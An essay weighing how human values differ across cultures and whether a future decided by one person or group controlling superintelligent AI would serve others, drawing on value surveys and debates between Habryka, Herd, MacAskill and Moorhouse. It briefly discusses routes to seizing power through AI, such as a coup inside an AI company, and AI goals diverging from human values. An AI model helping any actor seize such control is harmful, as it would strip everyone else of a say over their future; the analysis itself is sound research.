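# How human values differ across cultures, and how good a future decided by one actor would be for everyone else

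## The question and how values are measured

People disagree about what a good society would look like, and so far no single person's view has settled the matter for everybody. Advanced AI might change that. *The value of moral diversity*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the transition to advanced AI, describes several routes to concentrated power, including a coup by a small group inside an AI company or a government, a shift of wealth from workers to owners of capital as machines take over labour, and the dominance of one country over the rest. The extreme case is a *one-actor future*, in which one person or one like-minded group makes the decisions that fix how society and its resources are used. A president and advisers who all want the same things count as one actor, but a parliament of rival parties does not. The question is how good such a future would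 be for everyone who had no part in deciding it, if each of them judged it by their own ideal.

Suppose the person who decides the future cares only about felt happiness. With resources far beyond today's, she turns the matter of many star systems into computers that run minds in permanent bliss. These minds have no friends, learn nothing and attempt nothing. A second person wanted human beings to live full lives, with friendship, learning, beauty and some hardship to overcome, and he finds almost none of that in what she has built. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe nearly this case in *No Easy Eutopia* and point out that the two ideals hardly conflict at present. Money, schooling and health make people happier and also help them learn and keep friends, so people with either ideal have reason to want them. The conflict appears once somebody can design minds to order. If he had decided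 instead, she would see his world of striving and friendship as a huge waste of material that could have held bliss.

He might be reasonably happy with the future if a different actor decided it. For example, someone who wants people to live as they choose would probably let him keep his friends and his books.

Two assumptions hold throughout. The first is that the decider's AI does what the decider wants, which sets aside the separate danger of AI systems that pursue their own aims. The second is that how good a future is for each person is measured against that person's own ideal, so we don't first need to establish which ideal is correct.

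### Terms

*Value captured* is how good an outcome is by a given person's ideal, as a share of the best outcome attainable by that ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill develop such a scale for moral views, and it also works for one person. They set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Gambles determine the scores in between. Suppose someone is indifferent between getting a certain future for sure and taking a 30% chance of the best future with a 70% chance of extinction. That future then captures 30% of the value by that person's ideal. A future that the person thinks is worse than extinction scores below zero. The method only works for people who can compare any two outcomes and who treat gambles consistently, which many people can't or don't do.

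Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily, freely and at peace, on a restored Earth or, if they choose, beyond it. On this scale, anyone who would refuse to swap that world for a coin toss between the best possible future and extinction rates it at half of the attainable value or more. Many people would presumably refuse. Someone who accepts the toss must think that the common-sense utopia lacks at least half of the attainable value.

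It might miss scale. On *linear values*, twice the resources, used well, are worth twice as much, without limit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of a person who prefers 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years of it. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so on linear values even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Linear values can also be selfish. A person could want to own ever more galaxies, as a collector wants stamps, or want ever more shrines to himself.

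With *diminishing values*, each extra unit of resources adds less, so a modest share nearly satisfies them. Suppose that *n* well-used galaxies give a person *n*/(*n* + 1) of everything he could want. One galaxy brings him to 50% and 99 galaxies bring him to 99%, so the remaining billions together add about one percentage point. A decider with other tastes could satisfy him almost completely by giving up a tiny share of the galaxies, if she wanted to. Most people probably hold values of both kinds. Forethought thinks that wants for oneself are usually satisfied quickly and wants for the world more slowly, though the collector of galaxies is an exception.

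Two sets of values are *resource-compatible* when the same resources can largely satisfy both. Forethought imagines one group that cares only about bliss and another that cares mainly about wisdom. If both have linear values and they split the universe evenly, each gets 50% of what it wanted. If they can instead fill all of it with beings who are both very blissful and very wise, each might get most of what it wanted, although neither would have designed those beings alone. By contrast, two believers who agree that worship is the most important thing there is, but who worship different gods, can't both be served by the same act of worship. Either would find it easier to share a universe with someone who cares mostly about nature, so similarity of outlook is a poor guide to compatibility.

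*Reflective values* are what a person would value after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and thinking at length. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different effects on society. If they would agree once they both knew the true effects, they share the same reflective values on this point. Long reflection may also lead a person to conclusions he would not now want to reach. In Forethought's example, someone buying a birthday present for his partner suspects that after countless years of ethical thought he could no longer justify favouring the partner over a stranger, but he buys the present anyway. Value captured can therefore differ for the same person, depending on whether it is measured against his current ideal or the one he would reach after reflection.

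### The instruments

Nobody has measured how people around the world think galaxies should ideally be used, but researchers have gathered much relevant evidence with five main kinds of instrument.

Ronald Inglehart, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, and his team started the World Values Survey in 1981. About every five years, national teams question a representative sample of adults in private households, mostly face to face. In the 2017 to 2022 round, they aimed for an effective sample of 1,200 people per country, or 1,000 where the population is under two million. All teams work from one English questionnaire, which they must translate into every language that at least 15% of the country's population speaks. The topics include religion, family, work, trust, politics and tolerance. The survey shares a core of questions with the older European Values Study, and their joint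 file for 2017 to 2022 holds answers from more than 156,000 people in 92 countries or regions, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. The eighth round of the World Values Survey began in January 2024 and is planned to end in 2026.

Of the instruments covered here, these surveys give the best picture of how whole populations answer the same question and how their answers change over decades. With a sample of 1,200 people, a percentage is accurate to about three points either way. But a sample that size will usually include nobody who holds a value shared by only one adult in ten thousand, which is a problem if rare ideals matter. The questions are also about life as respondents know it. Whether the answers show what people really value is a separate dispute.

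The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz studied values, which are more general than opinions on particular issues. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, Schwartz (1994) distinguished ten types of value by the goal behind each: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people close to one) and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Pursuing power, for example, often conflicts with benevolence. In one version of his questionnaire, respondents rate 57 items from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In another, they read short portraits of people and rate how similar each person is to them.

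This instrument measures priorities in terms general enough to compare a teacher in Ghana with one in Japan. To check whether the choice of questionnaire affects the results, Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used the rating version with students and teachers in 67 countries, the portraits with representative samples in 19 European countries, and World Values Survey data from 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement about which values matter most. But because the terms are so general, a devout Catholic and a devout Hindu can give tradition the same high score and want quite different traditions to prevail. A rating of 7 also doesn't show whether the person would want twice as much of the thing if twice the resources were available.

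The moral foundations questionnaire, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, is narrower and covers only judgments of right and wrong. In the original version, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are to a moral judgment, such as whether someone suffered or whether someone showed a lack of respect for authority. They also rate how far they agree with a set of moral statements. Their answers yield scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity; a later version splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The scores can show that two people who both call themselves moral attend to different things, but not what either would give up for a principle, since agreeing with a statement requires no sacrifice.

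Economic games measure values through choices about real money. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum and decides how much, if any, to give to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, and then both get nothing. These games show what people do when generosity or indignation costs them money, and researchers can run the same game in a city and in a village of herders. The dictator game resembles a future decided by one actor, but only loosely. The stakes are commonly about a day's wages, the players know that a researcher is involved, and the money buys ordinary things. Giving away 30% of a small windfall therefore doesn't show what a person would do with control of the future.

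Judgments of invented cases are the most flexible of the five methods. A researcher describes a situation, such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, and asks what would be right. Changing one detail at a time shows which ones affect people's judgments, including details they would never have named as reasons. Only this method can ask people to judge a far-future society, but respondents have no experience of such a society, and a small change of wording may shift their verdict.

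### Reading a difference between countries

Reports of these studies often give national averages, but two countries' averages can differ noticeably even when their people's answers mostly overlap. For example, suppose two countries have equal populations, and the answers to a question follow a bell curve with the same spread in each, with averages half a standard deviation apart. The standard deviation is the usual measure of spread, and about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of their country's average. Psychologists conventionally call a gap of half a standard deviation medium-sized.

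The two curves cross midway between the averages, a quarter of a standard deviation from each. About 40% of people in the lower-scoring country score above the crossing point, and about 40% of people in the higher-scoring country score below it. These two portions make up the area the curves share, so the overlap is about 80%.

If the standard deviation within each country is 1, the variance within countries is also 1. Each national average lies 0.25 from the joint average, so the variance between countries is 0.25², or 0.0625, and the total variance is 1.0625. The *between-country share of variance* is the part of all the variation in individuals' answers that lies between country averages. Here it is 0.0625/1.0625, or about 6%. The other 94% is variation among people who live in the same country.

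Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) argue in *A New Way to Look at the Data* that researchers should report this kind of overlap alongside differences. They compared the attitudes, values and trust of groups defined by country, age, gender, education and other categories. Their summary for general readers, *People from different countries age groups and with different formal education level* (Science Trends), gives average similarities between 80% and 96%. For bell curves, that range corresponds to averages between half a standard deviation (80%) and a tenth of one (96%) apart.

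Differences between two countries can matter a great deal even when their answers overlap by 80%. If everyone above the point where the two distributions cross votes for some law, it fails in one country with 40% and passes in the other with 60%. Differences also add up across questions. With ten unrelated questions, each showing the same half-standard-deviation gap, the overlap between the countries' full sets of answers drops to about 43%, although the between-country share on each question is still 6%. So a person's nationality may be fairly easy to guess from a long questionnaire even when it is nearly impossible to guess from any one answer.

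A single actor, however, is an individual rather than a national average. On the example question, two people drawn at random from the same country differ on average by 1.13 standard deviations, and two people from different countries by 1.20. The expected gap between a person and the decider would therefore be only about 6% wider if the decider were a foreigner instead of a compatriot. This assumes that the decider is chosen at random, and people who come to hold sole power are unlikely to be a random sample of any population.

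The gap between two people's questionnaire answers also doesn't directly measure how much value one would get from a future the other designed. The two believers with different gods would both tell an interviewer that religion is very important in their lives, so the survey would record no difference between them. But if their values are linear, a future that either one designed could be nearly worthless to the other. The lover of bliss and the lover of wisdom would give quite different answers, yet they might share a universe with little loss to either.

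## The case that one person's ideal would serve most people well

Some writers think that real people's ideals differ much less than those of the two believers with different gods. On this view, once nobody is frightened, poor or misinformed, people want broadly similar things, so almost any human who decided the future would create one that most others would like.

### What people share

This view rests partly on a claim about biology. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, starts from the fact that complex organs depend on many genes working together. If gene B only helps animals that also carry gene A, natural selection can't favour B much until nearly every animal has A. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, each carried by 10% of the population. Only one individual in a million would have all six, so the genes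 would give their carriers almost no advantage and wouldn't spread. So once a complex adaptation exists, every member of the species has some version of it, except those with a mutation that breaks it. Birds, for example, all have wings, though some have smoother feathers than others.

Yudkowsky applies this to the brain. He cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of traits so common that anthropologists don't bother to report them, such as telling stories, making promises and feeling sexual jealousy. He concludes that people are "very nearly clones", apart from some differences between the sexes.

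Yudkowsky was mainly arguing against the habit of expecting alien or artificial minds to work like human ones, and his argument gives less support to the idea that people want the same future. Two people can have the same emotions in different proportions. Slightly more pride and slightly less compassion would count as a minor variation under his argument, but the difference could be very important in someone who decides the future. He also agreed, in reply to a reader, that the argument doesn't cover culture, because people can change many parts of an idea at once. It therefore puts no limit on how far religions and ideologies can differ.

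Others have questioned the biology. In *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010), Kaj Sotala presents Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's argument that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects, even if new complex ones take much longer. A trait can also persist in a minority of people because it helps its carriers only while it is rare, which may be true of psychopathy. According to one participant in the recent debate, Yudkowsky may no longer hold the unity claim.

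Yudkowsky's proposal for what an advanced AI should do requires less agreement between people. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that the AI should predict what humanity as a whole would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky calls the result *coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV. The AI would act on the wishes that converge. Arbital's later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds that people would know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. The AI would act only as far as most existing humans, after these improvements, wanted the same things. For example, nearly everyone might prefer not to be made into paperclips but still disagree about much else.

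In the recent debate, people often speak of a single person's CEV, meaning roughly that person's reflective values. CEV in this sense no longer filters out wishes that only the decider has. The AI carries them out even if everybody else would reject them after the same reflection.

### What a dictator would want

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Oliver Habryka (2026) asks what Putin would do if he had everything he wanted, no longer had to defend his position, and could make himself wiser and learn any fact. Habryka's best guess is that Putin, like the vast majority of people, would want a world full of flourishing beings who are happy in recognisably human ways. These beings might be copies of him, his descendants, or strange new minds. A reply, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, soon disputed this.

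Habryka mainly compares a future built on one person's values with an almost empty universe, or with one that follows the values of a random animal or of a current language model left to itself. He doesn't claim that all minds converge, and he allows that even humans might hold very different values after reflection. A future built on Putin's values would also be worse for Habryka than one built on his own. He wrote the essay quickly and hoped that somebody would make a better case.

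Seth Herd made a fuller case in the same year, arguing that secure power "probably purifies". He claims that most people have more empathy than sadism, and that past rulers were cruel mainly because they were insecure, short of resources or badly informed. On his account, a ruler with secure power and an honest superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) as his adviser would have none of these problems, and could make everyone else rich at almost no cost to himself. Herd also argues that the ruler's values would improve over decades or centuries.

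For the first step, he relies on the everyday observation that most people like and care for their children and pets, and that few give exactly nothing to strangers. He counts a person as basically good if their wish to see others do well outweighs any wish to see them suffer, and he thinks even most people classed as psychopaths meet this standard. He guesses that under 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but that the share is higher among those who reach power. Habryka points out that Putin has friends and almost certainly loves some people, and he puts the chance that Putin actively wants others to suffer at about 3%.

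Both writers attribute much of rulers' cruelty to their situation. Habryka, drawing on *The Dictator's Handbook*, argues that a ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off and crush his rivals, whatever he would prefer. Herd adds that many monarchs faced torture and death, for their families as well as themselves, if they lost power. He also gives an example of bad information, in which a Soviet regional party chief promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled output for years.

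Herd thinks that famines from mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people under dictatorships as malice did, though he notes that the figure depends on how one counts deaths that the ruler foresaw and accepted. A ruler who accepts a famine for the sake of his plans puts a low value on other people's lives, even though he isn't a sadist. Herd can reply that even a low value is enough once saving lives requires no sacrifice. His historical evidence is thin, however. He uses Russian serfdom to show that nobles exploited their serfs for money and seldom out of sadism, but he says that everything he knows about the period comes from asking AI models.

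Herd developed his argument in a debate with a writer called cousin_it, who draws the opposite conclusion from history. King Leopold II treated the Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, so cousin_it concludes that a ruler's cruelty depends mostly on how much power he has over his victims. Herd points out that Leopold also wanted rubber from the Congo, so we can't tell from this case whether power or greed was responsible. cousin_it argues that people a ruler doesn't need fare no better, citing the Native Americans, whose labour the early United States could do without. Herd answers that the settlers wanted their land. A ruler with billions of galaxies would have little reason to take anyone's land if he values extra resources less the more he has, but a ruler with linear values would always have a use for more.

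### Abundance, indifference and hatred

Herd argues that a ruler who cares about other people even slightly only has to tell his AI to make them richer than kings. But cousin_it doubts that the ruler would spend his surplus on the people who already exist, since he could create beings he likes better, or keep some people and discard the rest.

Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Habryka's essay, suggests that a selfish ruler might store nearly all the resources within reach to prolong his own life and keep a small court at his mercy. Habryka replies that almost everyone wants children and wants those children to have children, which would fill the universe in time. That is a reasonable answer to the fear of an empty universe, but other people might still disapprove of how the ruler's descendants live.

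A ruler might also use his power to torture his enemies forever. Habryka takes this seriously but argues that it would affect a limited number of people. A man who hates Bob can have him tortured on the old Earth while the rest of the universe flourishes, and very few people would want to make trillions of copies of Bob to torture. One commenter thinks this misunderstands obsessive hatred. Once Bob suffers as much as anyone can, the only way to hurt him more is to make another Bob, and no number would ever be enough. Habryka replies that this looks like a compulsion that few people would endorse on reflection. The commenter answers that the hater may foresee that reflection would lead him to release Bob, and may arrange his reflection so that the hatred survives.

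Habryka also expects that giving the ruler what he wants would cause little suffering as a by-product. The most efficient way to produce meat is to grow muscle and fat without a mind. Similarly, if a ruler wanted other people only so that they would admire him, the ideal admirers would have minds so simple that they probably couldn't suffer. Another commenter pointed out that Habryka applies this reasoning only to bad wishes. He expects a ruler who wants others to submit to be satisfied with simplified substitutes, but expects a ruler who wants others to be happy to insist on real people with full lives. The objection seems right to me. If simplified admirers can satisfy a vain ruler, simplified friends might satisfy an affectionate one, and the resulting universe would contain no torture but very little that anyone else values.

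A ruler could also do great harm without hating anyone. If he loved untouched nature but didn't care about wild animals, he might preserve their suffering across many planets. Herd's own list of risks includes a basically good ruler who never accepts that conscious AI systems matter morally.

### Values after centuries in power

Herd's central claim is that the long-run future would depend less on the values a ruler starts with than on those he reaches after decades or centuries of safety. Nobody could hurt this ruler, but he would still hear people call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and he would probably ask his adviser whether they had a point. If he wanted flattery, he would have to request it and would remember doing so, whereas people usually don't notice when they deceive themselves. Herd doubts that anyone can hold a grudge for centuries. He expects most people to end up as something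 like libertarian utilitarians, who want others to be free and happy but keep a lot of resources for their own projects.

Several commenters on both essays doubt that a ruler would choose to reflect on his values at all.

One of Herd's critics also doubts that reflection would lead where he expects. The critic argues that extreme comfort makes people complacent. People often improve because something in their lives feels wrong and they can no longer distract themselves from it, and a superintelligence could supply endless distractions. The critic imagines a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces difficulty only when he requests it, and thinks he probably wouldn't grow into the best version of himself.

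The ruler's ideal would also depend on how the adviser frames things. The adviser might point out contradictions in what the ruler says and help him resolve them, or it might tell him, truthfully, that he would feel more fulfilled if he studied Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology. Two rulers with the same starting values and equally honest advisers could therefore end up with different ideals. The critic also suspects Herd of projecting his own idea of progress onto everybody else. Herd finds it unlikely that a ruler would choose a dull future and never change his mind, and the critic compares Herd to a Christian who can't imagine that someone would never turn to God.

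Herd agrees that nothing is guaranteed, but says he doesn't expect anyone to change their values. He thinks the average person's present values would produce good results if that person had enough power and intelligence, and that the ruler would only need to tell the AI to make people's lives better. This answer avoids all of the critic's objections, but it drops the step that was supposed to lead different rulers to similar values. "Better" would then mean whatever the ruler already thinks it means. A well-meaning ruler with strong religious or political convictions might, in cousin_it's examples, impose conversion therapy on gay people or try to create a New Soviet Man.

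Another reader observed that many people today are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them, so a ruler might reshape culture to keep his subjects' good opinion. Herd concedes this, but he thinks the easiest way to win approval would be to give people what they want. Even if the ruler had his AI engineer their admiration, Herd thinks this needn't do much harm in itself. People whose ideal includes thinking for oneself would consider engineered admiration a serious loss.

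### How good is "good"?

Herd gives a 90 to 99% chance of good to very good outcomes if one person gains control of superintelligence and keeps it for as long as he wants. Habryka is more than 90% confident of a good outcome even if that person is Putin. Herd also gives a 1 to 10% chance of a truly horrible outcome with the individuals most likely to gain that control. None of these figures comes from data. Herd says he has spent limited time on the question and has found almost no other close analysis of it, and he calls his conclusions "far too uncertain to bet the future on". He prefers a single ruler only to a world in which many rivals control AI that can invent devastating weapons, and he would rather nobody built such systems until people understand them better.

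He uses "good" to mean that the people living in that future would approve of it on the whole, as would many of the most thoughtful people alive now. This is also a weaker standard than "close to the best attainable". He expects that some people with strong religious commitments or unusual philosophies would recoil from such a future. Under this standard, a future with traditional values locked in and everyone happy counts as fairly good.

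Suppose the ruler keeps 99% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies for projects that nobody else cares about and lets everyone else use the remaining 200 million well. Someone with diminishing values like those in the earlier example would get almost everything he wants, but someone with linear values who approved of how people used the 200 million would get only 1% of the attainable value. Herd could call this future good, though he accepts that a future that gives only part of its resources to widely shared goods might be a moral tragedy compared with the best one.

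Whether a future scores above or below zero can depend on who judges it. In the discussion of Habryka's essay, one commenter understood him to accept the eternal torture of thousands of people for the sake of an otherwise flourishing universe. The commenter had thought about this at length and held that preventing the torture mattered more than any amount of flourishing. Habryka called that position confused. On the scale of value captured, the same future could score high by Habryka's ideal and below zero by the commenter's, even though they were discussing the same imagined facts and had heard each other's arguments.

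## The case that one person's ideal would lose most of what others value

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in essays from August 2025 that people's ideals would probably end up far apart, and that a future built to fit one ideal exactly may contain little of what people with a slightly different ideal want. They disagree with Herd and Habryka, who expect a ruler who is safe and well advised to want roughly what other people want. In a summary of the argument, MacAskill writes that he was surprised how many people, including some who don't believe in objective moral truths, think a single ruler of the whole world would have quite a good chance of reaching a near-best future.

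The essays in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) often mention the "correct" moral view. MacAskill suggests that readers who doubt that any moral view is correct can substitute their own reflective values.

### Why present agreement may not last

Health, wealth and autonomy serve almost any aim, so someone who values bliss and someone who values full lives can agree on them for now. Forethought expects two theories of wellbeing to agree at first and diverge later in the same way. On the hedonist theory, a life goes well to the extent that it feels good, while on the preference-based theory it goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want. Curing diseases is worthwhile on both theories, although neither treats health as good in itself. Once technology can redesign minds, a hedonist might work towards uniform bliss, in which a mind has hardly any wants left. On the preference-based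 theory, such a life might get worse as the hedonist perfects it. Supporters of the two theories could still agree on ending disease and extreme poverty, but at some point no improvements would be left that both support.

Social pressure also makes people agree, or at least say they do. Someone with very unusual moral views risks losing friends and trading partners, and pressure from outside can change what a whole group believes. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. In 1890, its president reported a divine revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. A ruler with secure power would face no such pressure. Herd expects security to remove a ruler's reasons for cruelty, but it would also remove his reasons to keep his ideals close to everyone else's.

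People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot. After 10 metres they must still be close together, even if they took different directions, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. The comparison holds only if reflection is at least partly a random walk. If Herd is right that safety and honest advice push nearly everyone the same way, people's values will converge. Nobody has reflected for centuries with a superintelligent adviser, so we can't check who is right. Forethought adds that future people could change their own nature. Some might stay human while others become software and redesign themselves, each with differently trained advisers.

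Forethought also takes little reassurance from past moral progress, much of which happened because mistreated people protested and organised. Chickens can't do that, and digital minds designed to enjoy servitude won't want to.

### What could bring people together

Two people who accept the same moral theory might still want different futures. Two classical utilitarians, for example, both want the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, but they could disagree about which experience is best and which physical structure produces the most of it from a given amount of matter. The candidates include experiences that no human could have. People who also care about other goods have to decide how much each is worth relative to the others, and how quickly additional amounts of each become less valuable. Forethought calls such choices "free parameters" and sees no reason to expect different people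 to set them all the same way.

The result of reflection also depends on how a person reflects. When a strong intuition conflicts with a simple theory, some people give up the intuition and others give up the theory. People also differ in how far they are willing to move from their present views.

Moral realism is the view that some facts about value hold whatever anyone thinks. If it is true, people with different preferences might still come to agree, because intelligent people may discover these facts. But Forethought expects the truth to strike most people as very strange, and they might not act on it. Some philosophers think that a moral belief doesn't necessarily motivate anyone. If so, a ruler could learn that he ought to give up his galaxies and keep them anyway, much as people believe they should give more to charity and don't. Others think that a moral belief always motivates to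 some degree, but then a ruler who wants to keep his galaxies has a reason to avoid learning the truth.

If antirealism is true, there are no objective moral facts, and people have only their own starting points and ways of reflecting. An objectively correct way to reflect would lead them to the same views, but someone who rejects objective moral facts has little reason to think such a way exists. Forethought therefore thinks agreement is unlikely under antirealism, though it considers agreement more likely under realism.

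The argument about realism seems the weaker of the two. It shows that a ruler could ignore the moral truth, but a ruler who already wants to do whatever is right would follow it. Under antirealism, much depends on how exact the agreement has to be. Shared human nature might lead nearly everyone to want happy people with friends, even if it can't make them agree on one particular kind of happiness.

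Forethought also doubts the common view that humans would converge with each other while aliens and AI systems would not. It thinks shared human preferences can't settle so many details, so only something in the world itself, such as a very strong argument or the felt quality of an experience, could bring people close enough together. But that might lead aliens and AI systems to the same values too. Habryka's position in *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* resembles the view Forethought doubts, but he doesn't need exact agreement because he mainly compares Putin's future with an empty or inhuman one.

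### If values are fragile

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith found a similar problem in the debate about AI. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI whose goals differ even slightly from human values would create a future with almost nothing of worth. If it shared everything except our dislike of boredom, for example, it might replay one ideal experience forever. The reasoning is that two standards can match in all familiar cases and still diverge at the extremes, so whatever scores highest on one, out of a vast range of possibilities, will probably do badly on the other. The blogger Scott Alexander compares this to trains in the San Francisco Bay Area. The Red and Green Lines share a route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, but then the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on the opposite side of the map.

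Carlsmith pointed out in 2024 that this reasoning also applies to people. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant lives in a simulation that has no contact with reality. If Yudkowsky is right that value is fragile, their ideal futures would be nearly worthless to Carlsmith. Classical utilitarians often think like negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

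One could reply that people's values would become similar enough after reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody had defended. Habryka and Herd have since tried to defend something like it, though without systematic evidence.

Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better with the future than an AI that turns everything into paperclips. He also points out that, taken to its limit, the reasoning implies that a person could trust nobody with the future except herself at this very moment, since even a book or a bout of indigestion might change her values slightly. He cites Katja Grace, who compares values to faces. A face without a nose no longer looks human, but image generators trained on faces almost never leave out the nose. Perhaps people's ideals also differ as ordinary faces do, with no important part missing from any of them.

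A reply to Habryka from May 2026 argues that the same person could end up with very different values depending on the order in which things happen to him. If Hitler gained perfect knowledge before complete control over his own mind, he might realise that he had blamed the Jews for things they didn't cause, and give up his hatred. If he gained the control first, he might fear losing his ideals and fix them permanently. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's original proposal takes account of all the paths a person's reflection might follow. But Yudkowsky left open how to weigh paths that lead to different conclusions, and an actual ruler would follow only one path.

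In the discussion, the writer of the reply used beer as a more ordinary example. Most people dislike it at first. Some learn to enjoy it and are glad they did, while those who never learn don't miss it. The writer thinks that caring about strangers might be an acquired taste too. His critic answered that tastes depend on beliefs about what they will bring us, and that full knowledge would remove those that bring nothing. The critic had once taken a prescribed opioid and longed for it for a month, but after he recognised that it wasn't good for him, he no longer even enjoyed it. One person's experience with a drug is weak evidence about how a ruler would reflect over centuries.

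The same writer guesses that between 5% and 50% of people would make others suffer for its own sake even if nothing threatened them. A commenter estimates that fewer than 5% would want large-scale suffering after reflection. Neither has data. A ruler could also destroy most of what others value without wishing anyone harm. In the writer's examples, one ruler makes everybody mortal because he believes death gives life meaning, and another decides that intelligence is the problem and gets rid of it.

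### How much a small difference costs

When one ideal is pursued instead of a similar one, the loss depends on how much better the best futures are than merely excellent ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the gap is probably huge. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds with other designs might be capable of far more intense experiences. For someone with linear values, one arrangement of matter should yield the most value for the resources it uses, perhaps a planet with a long history or a moment of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. The ideal future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. A decision-maker who repeats a different one could lose nearly all the possible value by that person's standard.

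Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the value of a future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. A future full of happy, free clones could then fall far short of ideal because it lacks diversity. In their simple model, each of five independent factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, but the one at the 75th percentile scores only 0.034, or about 7% as much. In *Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures*, a critic calls the model a major mistake because a product of positive factors can never be negative, while the value of real futures easily could be. The objection is fair, but allowing for terrible futures wouldn't make the best ones easier to reach.

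An example invented for this report shows how much the result depends on the way value rises. Two people score a million possible futures. Each person's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the two sets have a correlation of 0.8, so they mostly agree. The first person then picks her favourite.

The highest of a million such scores is usually about 4.86, so that is roughly the score she gives her pick and the score he would give his own. Because the correlation is 0.8, he gives her pick about 0.8 × 4.86, or 3.89, on average. If value equals the score, he gets about 80% of what his own pick would have given him.

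Now suppose that value grows as *e* to the power of twice the score, so that each extra point multiplies it by about 7.4. He still scores her pick about 0.97 points below his own, but that now means he typically gets only *e* to the power of −1.94, or about 14%, of the value his own pick would give him. With a thousand futures to choose from, the top scores are about 3.24 and he gets about 27%. As the number of options increases, each person finds a future that suits them better, but the other person's favourite falls further short of it. These figures are typical results, and luck could easily move the 14% to 50% or 4%.

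He gets more if the correlation is higher or if value rises less steeply. With a million futures, a correlation of 0.95 would give him about 62%. If the correlation stays at 0.8 but value grows only as *e* to the power of the score itself, he gets about 38%. Multiplying many independent factors tends to produce this kind of distribution, which is a reason to use the exponential form, but nobody has measured how steeply value rises for real people's ideals.

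The future she picks is still very good by his standards. With the steeper rise, he values it about 2,400 times as much as an average future, and his own favourite about 17,000 times as much. Habryka could reasonably call her future good, and MacAskill could reasonably say it loses most of the attainable value.

### Objections

The example assumes that she ignores his scores. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that human values may refer to other people's values, because part of what people want is for others to get what they want. If she instead chooses the future with the highest sum of their two scores, each of them typically gets about 60% with the steeper rise in value. So the decider's concern for other people's ideals, and not only for their happiness as she understands it, can matter more than how similar her own ideal is to theirs. The commenter thinks it plausible, but not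 certain, that this concern would survive reflection in the right person.

People who value each additional good thing less may also escape much of the loss, because a small share of the resources would nearly satisfy them. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most such values are still hard to satisfy. For example, someone might think that one happy solar system already achieves half of all possible good. If he counts good and bad things separately and applies the same scale to both, one solar system's worth of misery, spread among billions of happy galaxies, cancels half of the possible good. If he subtracts the bad from the good before applying the scale, he is easier to satisfy, but he would oddly see no value in a future with a million galaxies of good things and a million of equally bad things. Adding one happy solar system to that future would then achieve half of all possible good.

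This reply shows that such values are awkward as a theory, but people can still hold them. If most people would be content with a good life in a pleasant society, even after reflection, a decider who wanted to satisfy them could do so with a small share of resources. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth could earn, and takes this as a sign that wealth alone doesn't make people devote most of their resources to others. But even 6% would be ample for people who value each additional resource less than the last.

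The essays' headline estimate is a judgment, not the output of a model. MacAskill's best guess is that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve 5 to 10% of its potential. He had earlier put the figure below 1%, then raised it to nearly 10% after meeting some of these arguments, and lowered it slightly after studying them more closely. The estimate covers all the ways humanity might survive, including futures in which many groups bargain with each other. Forethought thinks concentrated power would make such bargains less useful, so the same reasoning would probably give a lower figure for a one-actor future. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one author adds that a tiny percentage needn't mean a barren world, since our own world, without its suffering, might also score very low.

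Forethought argues that people shouldn't all seek power, even if they can't trust anyone else to build the right future. Someone who starts with a billionth of the world's power and multiplies it a hundredfold would raise the value of the future by only about one part in a million of what total control would give him. If values converge under good conditions, he can probably achieve more by helping to bring those conditions about. This calculation applies to ordinary people, but not to a leader who is already close to sole control.

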